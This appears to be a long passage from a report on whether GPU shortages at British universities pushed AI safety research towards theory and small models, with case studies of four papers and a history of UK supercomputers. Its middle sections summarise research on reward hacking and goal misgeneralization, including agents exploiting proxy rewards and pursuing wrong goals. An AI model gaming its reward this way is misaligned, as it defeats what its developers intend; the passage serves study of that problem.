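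The study's text analysis compares the words that different groups favoured in abstracts at AAAI, a general AI conference, from 2012 to 2018. A word scores highly if a group used it often but it was rare in the collection as a whole. Large technology firms scored higher on deep learning terms. Both firms and top-50 universities mentioned GPUs more than universities ranked 301–500, which leaned towards older methods such as support vector machines, most of which run well on an ordinary processor. The lower-ranked universities also wrote more about computational cost. Of the study's findings, this comes closest to the pattern claimed for Britain, in which people with less hardware do work that needs less computing. It may also reflect hiring, since a department of specialists in older methods has less use for GPUs.

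Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial, University College London and Edinburgh were all in the QS top 50, the group that gained in the study. These universities have several of Britain's best-known machine learning groups. If Britain followed the world pattern, the losses would have been mostly in departments at lower-ranked universities, which have received much less attention in arguments about British compute.

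The universities that gained did so largely by working with companies. Joint papers between firms and top-50 universities rose by about 26 per conference per year, roughly two-thirds of those universities' total gain. For universities ranked 301–500, joint papers rose by only about 4. Safety researchers who worked with a company would have depended on its goodwill, and such collaborations may have become less available since. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, reports suppressed collaboration between academia and industry. It leaves to later work whether academic and industry research topics are drifting apart.

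### Did anyone change subject?

If companies hire away the academics who work on large models, the publication data will look much as if scarcity had driven academics to smaller models. Suppose British academics write 100 papers a year, half of them on compute-heavy topics, and companies hire the academics who wrote 25 of those 50. The compute-heavy share of academic papers falls from 50% to 33%, and the academic share of compute-heavy papers falls too, although nobody has changed subject.

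Hiring on this scale is plausible. Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos (2021), in *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision*, studied 14,686 papers from five conferences between 2010 and 2019. They found that among the 100 authors ranked highest by their position in the co-author network, the share with industry affiliations rose from 20% to nearly 60%. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry. In Britain the obvious destination was DeepMind. Work (2016), in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, a master's dissertation at University College London, cites an estimate in *Nature* that DeepMind had at least 144 researchers and had hired 65% of them directly from academia. That would be over 90 people by 2016, not all of them from British universities.

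One study interviewed 12 machine learning researchers in Britain, the United States and Canada. Many of those who had moved to industry said that their research had not fundamentally changed, though their papers now counted as industry publications. An industry researcher thought that very few academic projects had changed course because of companies' interest in the field. However, another interviewee said that some work with very large datasets and computers was possible only in industry. The study can't settle how much industry changed research, because the sample was small, the interviewees recommended one another, and the interviews predated the language models of 2018 and later.

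Hiring and scarcity partly overlap as explanations. Some of Work's interviewees gave better resources as a reason to join a company, so a shortage of GPUs could have driven away the university researchers who needed them most. In that case, scarcity would have led researchers to change employers rather than topics. Britain would have lost academic research on large models either way, but the remedy would differ, because a new public machine is of little use to a university whose experts have left.

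Kotseruba and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence against a change of subject. They sorted the computer vision papers into 20 topics, such as face recognition and object tracking, and found that topics rose and fell similarly in academia and industry. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a study of about a million papers in several fields, which found that differences between academic and industry research gradually shrank and then held steady. Neither result rules out a difference in scale. "Deep convolutional networks" is one of the 20 topics, and a paper on that topic could have needed one GPU or several hundred. The computer vision result is also limited because only 548 of the papers came from industry alone, so Kotseruba and colleagues relied on joint papers, which also have academic authors.

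Academics may also have preferred questions that needed little compute all along. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), from researchers at the British innovation foundation Nesta, found that companies specialised in deep learning's hardware and infrastructure and paid less attention to health, ethics and law. It also found that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing and had perhaps begun to shrink. An academic interested in the law of automated decisions would have had little use for Baskerville in any year. If preference were the explanation, the academics working on such topics in 2021 should mostly have been working on them in 2015, whereas scarcity would have led researchers to switch to them in between.

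### Britain in the data

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted about 494,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and identified the topics in which each country specialised, meaning those that made up a larger share of its papers than of the world's. They describe Britain, one of the six most prolific countries, as having "sparse specializations in NLP [natural language processing] and classic algorithms". The classic algorithms include fuzzy logic and evolutionary algorithms, which usually need little computing.

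That result only half fits the scarcity claim, because natural language processing became one of the most compute-intensive fields. The bigger problem is that the figures pool three decades. A British strength in fuzzy logic may date from the 1990s, when nobody trained neural networks on GPUs. Zhou and colleagues also found that countries tend to move into topics close to the ones they already do well. On that evidence, Britain's specialities in 2021 would partly reflect those of 2005, regardless of what happened to JADE.

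Neither Besiroglu and colleagues nor Ahmed and Wahed broke down their main results for Britain, but much of the data is open, so somebody could. The simplest step would be to list the British models in the dataset of notable models and count how many of the largest came from universities. The sample would be small, so the estimate would be imprecise. If Britain had made ten such models and two came from universities, the 95% confidence interval for the universities' share would run from about 3% to 56%. DeepMind would also fill much of the list, which would make British academics look marginal even if they were doing as well as academics elsewhere.

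Repeating the OpenAlex analysis with British papers would give much larger numbers. The useful figure would be the difference between Britain and the rest of the world. If British academics' share of compute-heavy subfields fell no faster than that of academics elsewhere, the cause was probably the global divide rather than anything about British machines.

Following individuals would be better still. Someone could list everyone who published on a compute-heavy topic from a British university before 2017, then see who had left for industry by 2022, who had stayed on the topic, and who had remained an academic but moved to work that needed less compute. The scarcity claim is about the last group. JADE 2 offers a further test because it served only some universities. If scarcity changed what academics worked on, those whose universities joined should have moved towards larger experiments than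 similar academics at other universities. The comparison would be imperfect, since the universities that joined presumably had more people who wanted GPUs.

### Finding the safety papers

None of these counts separates safety papers from the rest of machine learning. The closest is Hao and colleagues' security category, which covers resistance to deliberate attacks and overlaps with interpretability. Papers in that category used fewer GPUs than the median, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hao and colleagues gave each paper only one subject, so a safety paper about a language model would probably have been classified under language.

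Searching for the word "safety" would not work either, because it would bring in papers on road accidents and drug trials and miss most interpretability papers. A proper count would require labelling a few thousand abstracts by hand, training a classifier on those labels, and publishing how many safety papers it missed and how many other papers it wrongly included. The choice of sources matters as much, because a good deal of early safety work appeared in workshops or only as preprints. Zhou and colleagues excluded workshop papers, and Ahmed and Wahed used only leading conferences.

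Each paper would then need three further labels:

- the kind of work, from proofs and toy environments to full training runs
- the size of the largest model in the experiments, relative to the largest of that year
- the source of the compute, which authors often name in their acknowledgements

Researchers could use publication data to examine whether British academic safety papers moved towards proofs and small models faster than other British machine learning papers, and faster than safety papers from better-equipped universities abroad.

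British academics may have published too few safety papers before 2023 to show whether their research moved away from large models. If the share of papers on large models fell from 30% in an early period to 20% in a later one, a researcher would need about 290 papers from each period to detect the fall reliably. Records of planned research would help more than a larger count of publications. Doctoral students usually write a research plan in their first year, and a university could compare those plans with the finished theses to see how often students replaced a planned experiment on a large model with one on a small model.

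## Case reports: British safety papers and the compute behind them

Publication data can show whether academics moved away from large models, but not what a particular author would have done with more GPUs. Individual papers give better evidence of that, because authors usually name their models and employers, sometimes describe their hardware, and occasionally admit that they lacked the resources for an experiment.

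Four papers with authors at British universities range from pure theory to tests of the largest language model that outsiders could use. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proved theorems about badly specified goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained small programs to play simple video games. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a test of whether language models repeat popular misconceptions and ran it on GPT-3. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) found a way to train neural networks in fewer steps. It is not presented as safety research, but it is included here because it is the only one of the four to report that a limited computing budget shaped its experiments.

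| Paper | Authors' employers | Largest model | Hardware or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Oxford, Cambridge, Mila in Montreal | None | A personal laptop |
| Langosco and colleagues | Cambridge, Edinburgh, Tübingen, DeepMind | A small game-playing network | About 30 GPU-hours on a V100 for each training run |
| Lin and colleagues | Oxford, OpenAI | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | OpenAI's API, through its academic access programme |
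| Mindermann and colleagues | Oxford, Toronto, Cohere | Standard image networks and a compact relative of BERT | Not stated |

None of the four papers credits JADE or Baskerville in its acknowledgements.

### Reward hacking: a proof and a laptop

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. People rarely manage to write everything they want into a reward function, so they train the agent on a proxy, and a higher proxy score does not always mean better behaviour. Skalse and colleagues cite a racing game in which a boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

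They wanted to know when a proxy is guaranteed to be safe. Write J_true(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under the reward function people really want, and J_proxy(π) for what it earns under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress but makes the result worse.

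Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is safe, because whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, the owner values that set at least as much. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Ignoring small differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that counts them equally ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (worth 3). The same proxy would be safe if the kitchen were worth 2.

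Under the main theorem, if the set of possible policies has room to move in every direction, as the set of all policies does, the only safe proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score, which teach the agent nothing. A policy's average total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. Each policy can therefore be drawn as a point in space, and a reward function as a slope across that space. If two slopes point in different directions, some move goes up one and down the other, and a set with room to move in every direction contains policies that differ by such a move. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because that set has room to move in it too. Safe and useful proxies are guaranteed to exist only if the agent must choose from a finite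 list of policies.

Skalse and colleagues wrote a program that lists which rankings of policies a reward function can produce. With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 24 ways to rank them, and a reward function can produce 12 of them. When the conference asked about compute, they reported using nothing beyond a personal laptop with integrated graphics.

More compute would not have improved the theorem, which holds for an agent of any size as long as its world has finitely many situations and actions. But the theorem can't be used to predict how often hacking occurs. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward can count as hackable solely because of a strange policy that training would never find. An agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, which would earn it a low proxy reward and a high true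 reward. The researchers called for "extensive empirical work" on how often reward hacking happens and how bad it is, and noted that people had usually managed to avoid it so far. An earlier experimental study they cite tried hand-made proxies in nine settings and found hacking in five.

Later researchers have kept the definition but worked around its strictness. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical and uses it to prove that a repaired reward function is safe relative to a set of two policies, one of them a reference policy. This guarantee is much weaker than one covering every possible policy, but the 2022 theorem shows why nobody should expect the stronger one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which cites Skalse and colleagues, separates flawed rewards from badly constrained environments, where an agent exploits a bug, but says the line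 between the two is fuzzy.

### Goal misgeneralization: 30 hours on one GPU

Langosco and colleagues studied a failure that can happen even when the reward function is right. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always earned the reward in training. They called this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent becomes incompetent in a new situation.

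They produced the same kind of failure in other games:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
- An agent trained to open chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, collected every key it could find when keys became plentiful, although it earned nothing for the spare ones.

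Each training run took about 30 hours on a V100. The average JADE 2 user's 6,000 GPU-hours a year would have covered 200 runs, each within the machine's six-day limit for single-GPU jobs. The games are simple enough to simulate quickly, so the agent could play 200 million steps per run, or about 1,850 a second. Training GPT-3 once on JADE 2 would have used as much GPU time as about 117,000 of these runs.

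Each run took little compute, so the team could investigate the causes of the failure by training a series of agents that differed only in how often the coin appeared in a random place. Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. No British machine could have trained a similar series of models at GPT-3's scale.

They also found that the two halves of the agent, which learn together, had learned different wrong goals. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave the highest value to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials that reached it.

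It is much less clear what this implies for large language models. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares how well an agent's behaviour fits the pursuit of a goal with how well it fits fixed rules without one. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid and warned that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. A language model's possible goals are also much harder to list than the squares on a grid.

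*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a speculative case at larger scale. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, competently answered questions its developers had not meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. The paper's conjecture is that the model had learned the wrong goal from a sound reward. Testing this properly would have required changing InstructGPT's training and comparing the results, which outsiders could not do because OpenAI had not released the weights.

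Researchers were still using small worlds in 2025, when *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compared two training approaches in simple grid mazes. The usual approach maximises the average score over many random levels, so an agent can do well while failing in the rare levels where the proxy and the real goal differ. The alternative trains on levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. In theory, an agent that approximately minimised its worst-case regret could not misgeneralise in this way. In the experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find such an agent. The paper makes progress on the 2021 problem but does not test it on larger models. Its use of grid mazes also suggests that researchers had reasons other than the British GPU shortage to prefer small worlds.

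### TruthfulQA: the largest model, through an API

Lin and Evans worked at Oxford, and Hilton at OpenAI. They wrote 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One was what happens if you smash a mirror, and the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A language model learns to predict human writing, so a popular falsehood can be a good prediction. If this causes the false answers, larger models should give more of them, because they predict text better.

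The results mostly agreed. The table gives the share of answers that the researchers judged true and the share they judged both true and informative. They counted "No comment" as true because it asserts nothing false, so a model can score well on truth without saying anything useful.

| Model | Parameters | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37% | 14% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32% | 19% |
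| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 44% | 10% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 1.3 billion | 38% | 16% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 2.7 billion | 40% | 22% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 6 billion | 27% | 18% |
| Human | – | 94% | 87% |

Truthfulness does drop as models get larger, partly because small models give vague answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall steadily with size in either family, and the smallest models did worst by that measure. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, which showed that the larger models were not simply confused by the style of the questions.

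GPT-3's largest version contributed little to the finding about size. Most of the decline in truthfulness in the GPT-3 family had happened by 6.7 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which anyone could download, showed a similar decline. Lin and colleagues had also removed questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so 437 of the questions were chosen partly because this model failed them. The other 380 were unfiltered, and on those the largest GPT-3 had a slightly higher average truth score than the 6.7-billion version (0.28 against 0.26). A British group with one JADE 2 server could therefore have found the main trend without OpenAI's help.

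Access to the largest model mattered more for another result. Lin and colleagues gave it six prompts, and it answered truthfully 20% of the time with the standard prompt and 58% with one that encouraged truthful answers. Changing the prompt made far more difference than changing the model's size. They couldn't have measured this at 175 billion parameters without OpenAI, because Meta and the BLOOM team had not yet released models that large.

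The work took very little compute. Six prompts for each of 817 questions make 4,902 answers. At about 300 tokens each, including the prompt, that is 1.5 million tokens, or between 1.5 and 15 A100 GPU-hours, depending on how efficiently the chips run.

Marking the answers took much longer. The researchers tested 19 combinations of model and prompt and judged all 15,523 answers themselves. At half a minute each, that would take 129 hours. They described human evaluation as costly and trained a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters to do the marking. It agreed with the human verdict 90 to 96% of the time on models it had not seen. They also trained it through OpenAI's API, so an outsider could fine-tune a company's model without holding its weights, though only in the ways the company offered.

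Lin and colleagues, who used GPT-3 through an API, could not look inside the model to see whether it somehow represented the true answer while giving the false one. They attributed this to the state of interpretability research rather than to a lack of access. They also predicted that making GPT-3 five times larger would be unlikely to improve its scores dramatically.

Companies then ran the test on their own newer models, and Lin and colleagues added the results to the paper. The models included DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had been trained or prompted to be more helpful and honest. On a multiple-choice version of the test, truthfulness rose again at the largest sizes. The gains were slow. Extending InstructGPT's trend line to 10^20 parameters, over 500 million times GPT-3's size, would give a score of only 48%, against 95% for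 a human. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress than this and noted that each line was based on three points. Anthropic's model still became less truthful with size when the company left out the step that built in an honesty prompt. The original trend thus fit models trained only to imitate text fairly well, but it was a poor guide to later models that companies had trained differently.

### Prioritized training: a budget limit in print

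Large datasets contain many examples that are mislabelled, and many that a model has already learned. Mindermann and colleagues proposed skipping both. Their method, RHO-LOSS, works as follows:

1. Train a small, cheap model on data set aside for the purpose, and record its error on every training example.
2. At each step of training the main model, draw a large batch at random, typically 320 examples, and measure the main model's error on each.
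3. Subtract the small model's error from the main model's.
4. Train on the 32 examples where the difference is largest, and ignore the rest.

The difference between the two models' errors is small for examples the main model has already learned, because its error on them is low, and for mislabelled examples, because both models have high errors. The remaining examples are mostly ones the main model could learn but hasn't yet. On Clothing-1M, a set of about a million labelled pictures of clothes collected from the web, the method needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and ended 2 percentage points more accurate.

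The saving in arithmetic was much smaller, about 2.7 times. Measuring the error on an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so choosing 32 examples from 320 takes more than three times as much as learning from them. Mindermann and colleagues said they had designed their software to save time rather than compute, and they suggested spreading the selection work over additional machines. The method therefore does less to relieve scarcity than it first appears to, because an academic with one server gets only the smaller saving, while a company with spare GPUs can finish a training run much sooner.

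They also showed that one small model could guide the training of seven different types of main model, and that it worked across many training settings. For those tests they used moderate-sized, clean datasets "to fit our computational budget", which made their results look weaker because their method does better on messy web data. They still completed 40 training runs across five types of network on Clothing-1M. They don't say what the budget was or whose machines they used.

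The paper leaves open whether the method speeds up the training of large language models, which its introduction gives as a motivation. The two text experiments fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, on small datasets for judging grammar and sentiment, and none of the paper's seven datasets was used to train a text generator. According to the list of contributions, two authors affiliated with Cohere, a company that sells language models, ran early language-model experiments under a colleague who worked at both Cohere and Oxford. Those experiments may have failed, taken too long or not fitted the paper.

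### Ways round the shortage

API access was the cheapest way to use a large model, but it left Lin and colleagues dependent on OpenAI's permission. They reduced that dependence by also testing models that anyone could download, such as GPT-J, so other researchers could still have checked the trend if OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3. Their paper also reflected poorly on OpenAI, since its best model gave informative falsehoods 42% of the time. But its publication is weak evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism in general, because a project that OpenAI refused would have produced no paper.

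Joint appointments and company co-authors gave academics access to people as well as machines. Mindermann and colleagues' paper had eleven authors, three of them with Cohere affiliations. According to a note, one of the three, Winnie Xu of the University of Toronto, did the work at Cohere. The arrangement resembles an internship, though that word isn't in the note.

A company can pay for experiments that a university can't, but it may also have a say in which results its staff publish. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop version of the paper, also had authors from Cohere, so the company was involved for at least a year.

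A paper with a company co-author doesn't always use the company's large machines. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind ran only the 20-by-20 grid experiment for Langosco and colleagues, following a specification that two Cambridge researchers had written, and joined after the conference's deadline for adding authors. A count based on industry authors would class this paper as having access to company hardware, but nothing in it suggests that the team used any.

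Charitable money also paid for research. The goal misgeneralization project began at AI Safety Camp, which brought the original team together and funded the project alongside Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The amounts are not on record, but at the £0.55 per GPU-hour that Cambridge charged for its A100s, a 30-hour run would cost about £17, so even a small grant could have covered many runs. A team funded by people worried about catastrophic risk is freer to study that risk than to conclude that it is overblown. None of the four papers reports donated cloud time.

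Using fast simulators does not reduce researchers' independence. Langosco and colleagues adapted Procgen, a public set of simple games that generate new levels automatically, and built on someone else's published training code. However, their question had to fit inside a game. Borrowing trained networks also imposes limits. Mindermann and colleagues started their clothing classifiers from networks already trained on another image collection, which saved GPU-hours but meant accepting whatever those networks had learned. Their workshop paper also suggested that researchers could share the chosen sequence of training examples so that others would not have to repeat the selection.

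Finally, academics could write a test and let companies run it, as happened when DeepMind tested Gopher on TruthfulQA. This needs hardly any academic compute, but the companies decide which models to test and whether to publish a bad score.

### Why the researchers worked at this scale

The scarcity claim predicts that British researchers would have used larger models if they could. TruthfulQA partly supports this. An Oxford team used the largest version of GPT-3 as soon as OpenAI offered access, so they evidently did not prefer small models. But they had lacked permission to use a company's model, which a larger Baskerville cluster would not have given them.

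The question the reward hacking paper asked better explains its theoretical approach than scarce compute does. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any policy could exploit a proxy, and no number of training runs can settle a question about every possible policy. Scarcity might still have influenced their choice of question. But Joar Skalse had already co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Langosco and colleagues cite as an early analysis of systems that learn their own optimisation process. His interest in conceptual safety questions began before GPT-3, when far fewer people saw a reason to want thousands of GPUs.

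Langosco and colleagues gave a scientific reason for their choice. They wrote that failures of ability and failures of goals are hard to tell apart in ordinary supervised learning, whereas reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction. Simple games also let them move one coin and change nothing else. Lack of money could have forced the same choice, although their paper doesn't mention wanting larger models. But each run took 30 GPU-hours, far less than even an average JADE 2 user had, so they would probably have used more if hardware had been the main constraint.

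A shortage of AI safety posts may explain more about this paper than a shortage of GPUs. Its original authors met through a volunteer-run camp, and David Krueger of Cambridge joined as a senior author only after they had released the first version. People who work on a subject without an established group tend to choose experiments that a few collaborators can finish, whatever machines are nearby. More GPUs would not have created more posts, although academics who already had posts could have used them.

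Supervisors' taste is the hardest explanation to test. Krueger co-wrote both the reward hacking paper and the goal misgeneralization paper, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, also of Cambridge, co-wrote the first and commented on drafts of the second. Two of the three safety papers therefore came partly from one small group. If that group preferred clean theoretical questions and toy environments, its preference would look like a national pattern in a sample this small. But the same people produced both theorems and experiments, so the preference can't have been for theory alone.

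Mindermann and colleagues' remark about their budget is still the most direct statement about compute. It shows that Oxford researchers trimmed some experiments in a paper about efficiency to save computing, but did not give up the subject. None of the three safety papers contains a similar remark. Lin and colleagues complained about the cost of human marking, and Skalse and colleagues about the limits of their definitions. Authors seldom explain in a conference paper what they would have done with more money, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that they had enough.

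### How the choice of papers could mislead

These four papers are well known, and a small experiment becomes well known when its result is striking despite its size. If most attempts to study safety in toy worlds were inconclusive because the worlds were too small, a selection of well-known papers would miss them and make small-scale research look more productive than it was.

All four papers appeared in 2021 or 2022, after JADE 2 had opened or shortly before the other new machines did. They give no information about 2018 to 2020, when the first JADE was the only public machine designed for machine learning. Their British authors worked at Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh, which had more money and better connections to companies than most universities. A researcher at a less wealthy university may have had the same idea as Lin and colleagues but lacked a collaborator at OpenAI to develop it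 with.

The sample is also too small to show how safety researchers used public machines. Even if the four papers were a random draw, the lack of any credit to JADE would be consistent with about half of all British safety papers using it. Authors also forget to name machines or see no reason to. Mindermann and colleagues, for example, measured speed in passes through the data because, they said, wall-clock time depends mainly on hardware and implementation details outside their scope.

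Selecting papers by the machine they used, rather than by their fame, would create the opposite bias. Armour listed 65 articles that used JADE 2, and reading them all would turn up any safety papers among them. But all their authors had found a use for a GPU, so the list would leave out theorists such as Skalse and anyone who gave up before applying for time. A fairer approach would be to find British safety papers through a wide search and ask each author which larger experiment, if any, they had considered and dropped.

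Only the prioritized training paper shows any sign of such an experiment. Its list of contributions credits Xu and Adrien Morisot with the early work on language models but doesn't explain why that work went no further.

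## Comparisons: other countries, and Britain after the shortage eased

If a shortage of GPUs pushed British safety researchers towards small models and theory, academics in countries with bigger public machines should have shifted less in that direction, and British academics should have taken up larger models once new machines opened at home. Well-known American papers give little support to the first prediction. The second is harder to judge because much besides the hardware changed after 2022.

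### Public machines abroad

The UK government's panel compared Britain's A100s, which numbered fewer than 1,000, with the 14,000 in Leonardo, an Italian machine, and the 6,000 in Perlmutter, an American one. The comparison exaggerates the advantage for machine learning researchers abroad, because they shared both machines with other sciences. Leonardo also opened only in November 2022, too late to affect European papers of the period. Perlmutter belongs to the US Department of Energy, which gives most of the machine's time to the department's own fields, such as fusion and materials. A Berkeley computer scientist who wanted to study dishonest language models therefore had little claim on Perlmutter, even though it was on the hill above the campus.

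American academics were short of GPUs too, by some standards. The panel cited Anthropic's suggestion that the US public sector would need about 100,000 top-grade GPUs to compete with private laboratories. Perlmutter had 6% of that number, and Britain's A100s came to about 1%.

National comparisons are also less precise because academics could use machines in other countries. British researchers could apply for time on the European machines Leonardo and LUMI, and on Frontier, the largest American public machine. A team led from University College London used deep learning on Frontier to speed up drug discovery. The panel expected access to foreign machines to shrink, since many European machines were due to close by 2027 and Britain had no right to use their successors. That worry has since eased. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology,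 describes Britain as a member of EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership.

### BigScience

France is the best example of a government giving academics enough compute to train a model of GPT-3's size. BigScience, the volunteer project that trained BLOOM, had about a thousand participants and more than a million GPU-hours on the public supercomputer Jean Zay. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, organised the project, so BigScience also had experienced engineers.

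The BLOOM paper lists Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen and Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University among its authors, in the group that worked on evaluation and interpretability. British academics could evidently work on a very large model even though Britain lacked a suitable machine, but they had to join a project that others had started.

The BLOOM paper includes modest safety-relevant work. The team tested the model for social stereotypes in English and French, examined which grammatical features its internal values encoded, and released the weights under a licence that forbids a list of harmful uses. None of this required training a second model or addressed deception or badly learned goals. Plentiful compute gave academics a large model to study, but it did not make safety in this narrower sense a main subject.

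The release did make such work possible for others, as easily in Britain as in France. This weakens any comparison of the two countries, because British researchers benefited from French GPU-hours as soon as the weights were public.

### American safety groups

American university groups did well-known safety work before 2023, and much of it used models that would have fitted on one JADE 2 server:

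- Alexander Pan and colleagues at Caltech and Berkeley studied reward hacking in 2022 with agents in simulated traffic, a simulated pandemic, a blood-sugar controller and an Atari game. More capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour.
- Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, at MIT and Northeastern University, found where GPT-2 stored particular facts and edited them. They also tested the method on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.
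- Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley looked for a way to read from a model's internal values whether a statement was true, even when the model's answer was false. Their largest models had 11 billion parameters.

In the last of these, the Berkeley group used smaller open models to answer a question that Lin and colleagues could not investigate in GPT-3. A British group could have done the same.

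When American academics did use the largest models, they mostly relied on access that companies gave them. Stanford's HELM project compared 30 language models in 2022, many of them through APIs. TruthfulQA, from Oxford, had also used APIs a year earlier.

These papers are few and famous, so they cannot show that British and American groups worked at the same scale on average. They do make it hard to argue that a British shortage produced a distinctively British kind of safety research. Most of these American authors probably had only a few departmental servers and no realistic way to get thousands of GPUs, so the comparison cannot rule out that a worldwide shortage produced the same kind of research in both countries.

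### From 3,000 accelerators to Isambard-AI

The government panel's figure of at least 3,000 new accelerators was a judgement based on existing British supply, the investments of competing countries, and the needs of a growing field that also wanted to train large models. The panel wanted to support projects more ambitious than BLOOM or GLM-130B. On 3,000 A100s, BLOOM's final training run would have taken about 15 days. The panel wanted the machine by summer 2023, with rented cloud time until then, and a Canadian-style system in which any AI researcher could get a single GPU for small experiments.

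The government provided more chips than the review had recommended, but missed the review's target date. In 2023, *Design Specifications for AI Research Resource (RR)*, a set of slides from STFC, a research council that runs national laboratories, cited the review and described plans for over 5,000 NVIDIA chips in Bristol and over 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge. These became Isambard-AI and Dawn, the first two machines of the AI Research Resource (AIRR).

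| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Dawn launched in Cambridge, with Intel chips |
| March 2024 | First phase of Isambard-AI, 168 NVIDIA chips |
| July 2024 | About 400 Intel chips on Dawn open to early users |
| 30 September 2024 | Isambard 2 retired |
| 15 November 2024 | JADE 2 stopped running jobs |
| July 2025 | AIRR opened, with 5,448 NVIDIA chips in Isambard-AI |
| October 2026 | Zenith replaced Dawn in applications for AIRR time |
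| April 2027 | Baskerville's successor due in full service |

The new supercomputers became available later than their launch dates suggest. ITPro's *Dawn, one of the UK's most powerful supercomputers* puts Dawn's launch in 2023. But in a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, ministers said that Dawn was not yet publicly operational in July 2024 and that Isambard-AI was still under construction. DCD (2024), a trade publication, dates Isambard-AI's first phase to March of that year. *System Specifications*, from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), lists only 168 chips in that phase and 5,280 in the second. Each is a GH200, which combines an ordinary processor with an H100 GPU.

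Isambard 2's retirement had little effect on machine learning groups. It had some P100 GPUs, according to DCD, but it was mainly an Arm machine. JADE 2 was a bigger loss. Its operators stopped accepting new groups on 1 September 2024, ended computing on 15 November and withdrew all access on 6 January 2025, according to the University of Sheffield. So for about eight months the most widely used British machine for neural networks was gone and its replacement had not fully opened, although early users had time on parts of the new machines. If compute limited British safety research, large-model work begun in those months should have dipped. Publication data could test this once enough of those papers are out.

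In *Early access*, Morris and Missier invited University of Birmingham users to test Baskerville's replacement, the Baskerville National Compute Resource, from October 2026 and warned them to expect interruptions. Researchers elsewhere presumably face another wait until it is fully running.

At 30% of peak speed, the fraction that matched earlier runs on A100s, all of Isambard-AI could train a model the size of GPT-3 in a little over two days. JADE 2 would have needed about 290 days. DSIT's figure of 21 exaFLOPS for the AIRR is a more flattering measure. It works out to nearly four petaFLOP/s per chip, which is the H100's peak for 8-bit numbers when the chip can skip zeros. In the 16-bit arithmetic typical for training, the peak is just under one petaFLOP/s.

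### Who gets the time

Academics can apply for much more compute than JADE 2 users had. The table lists the routes in BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and the tracks the government reserved for other users. A dash means the sources give no figure.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Length | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Researchers in universities, companies and elsewhere |
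| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Small and medium-sized companies |
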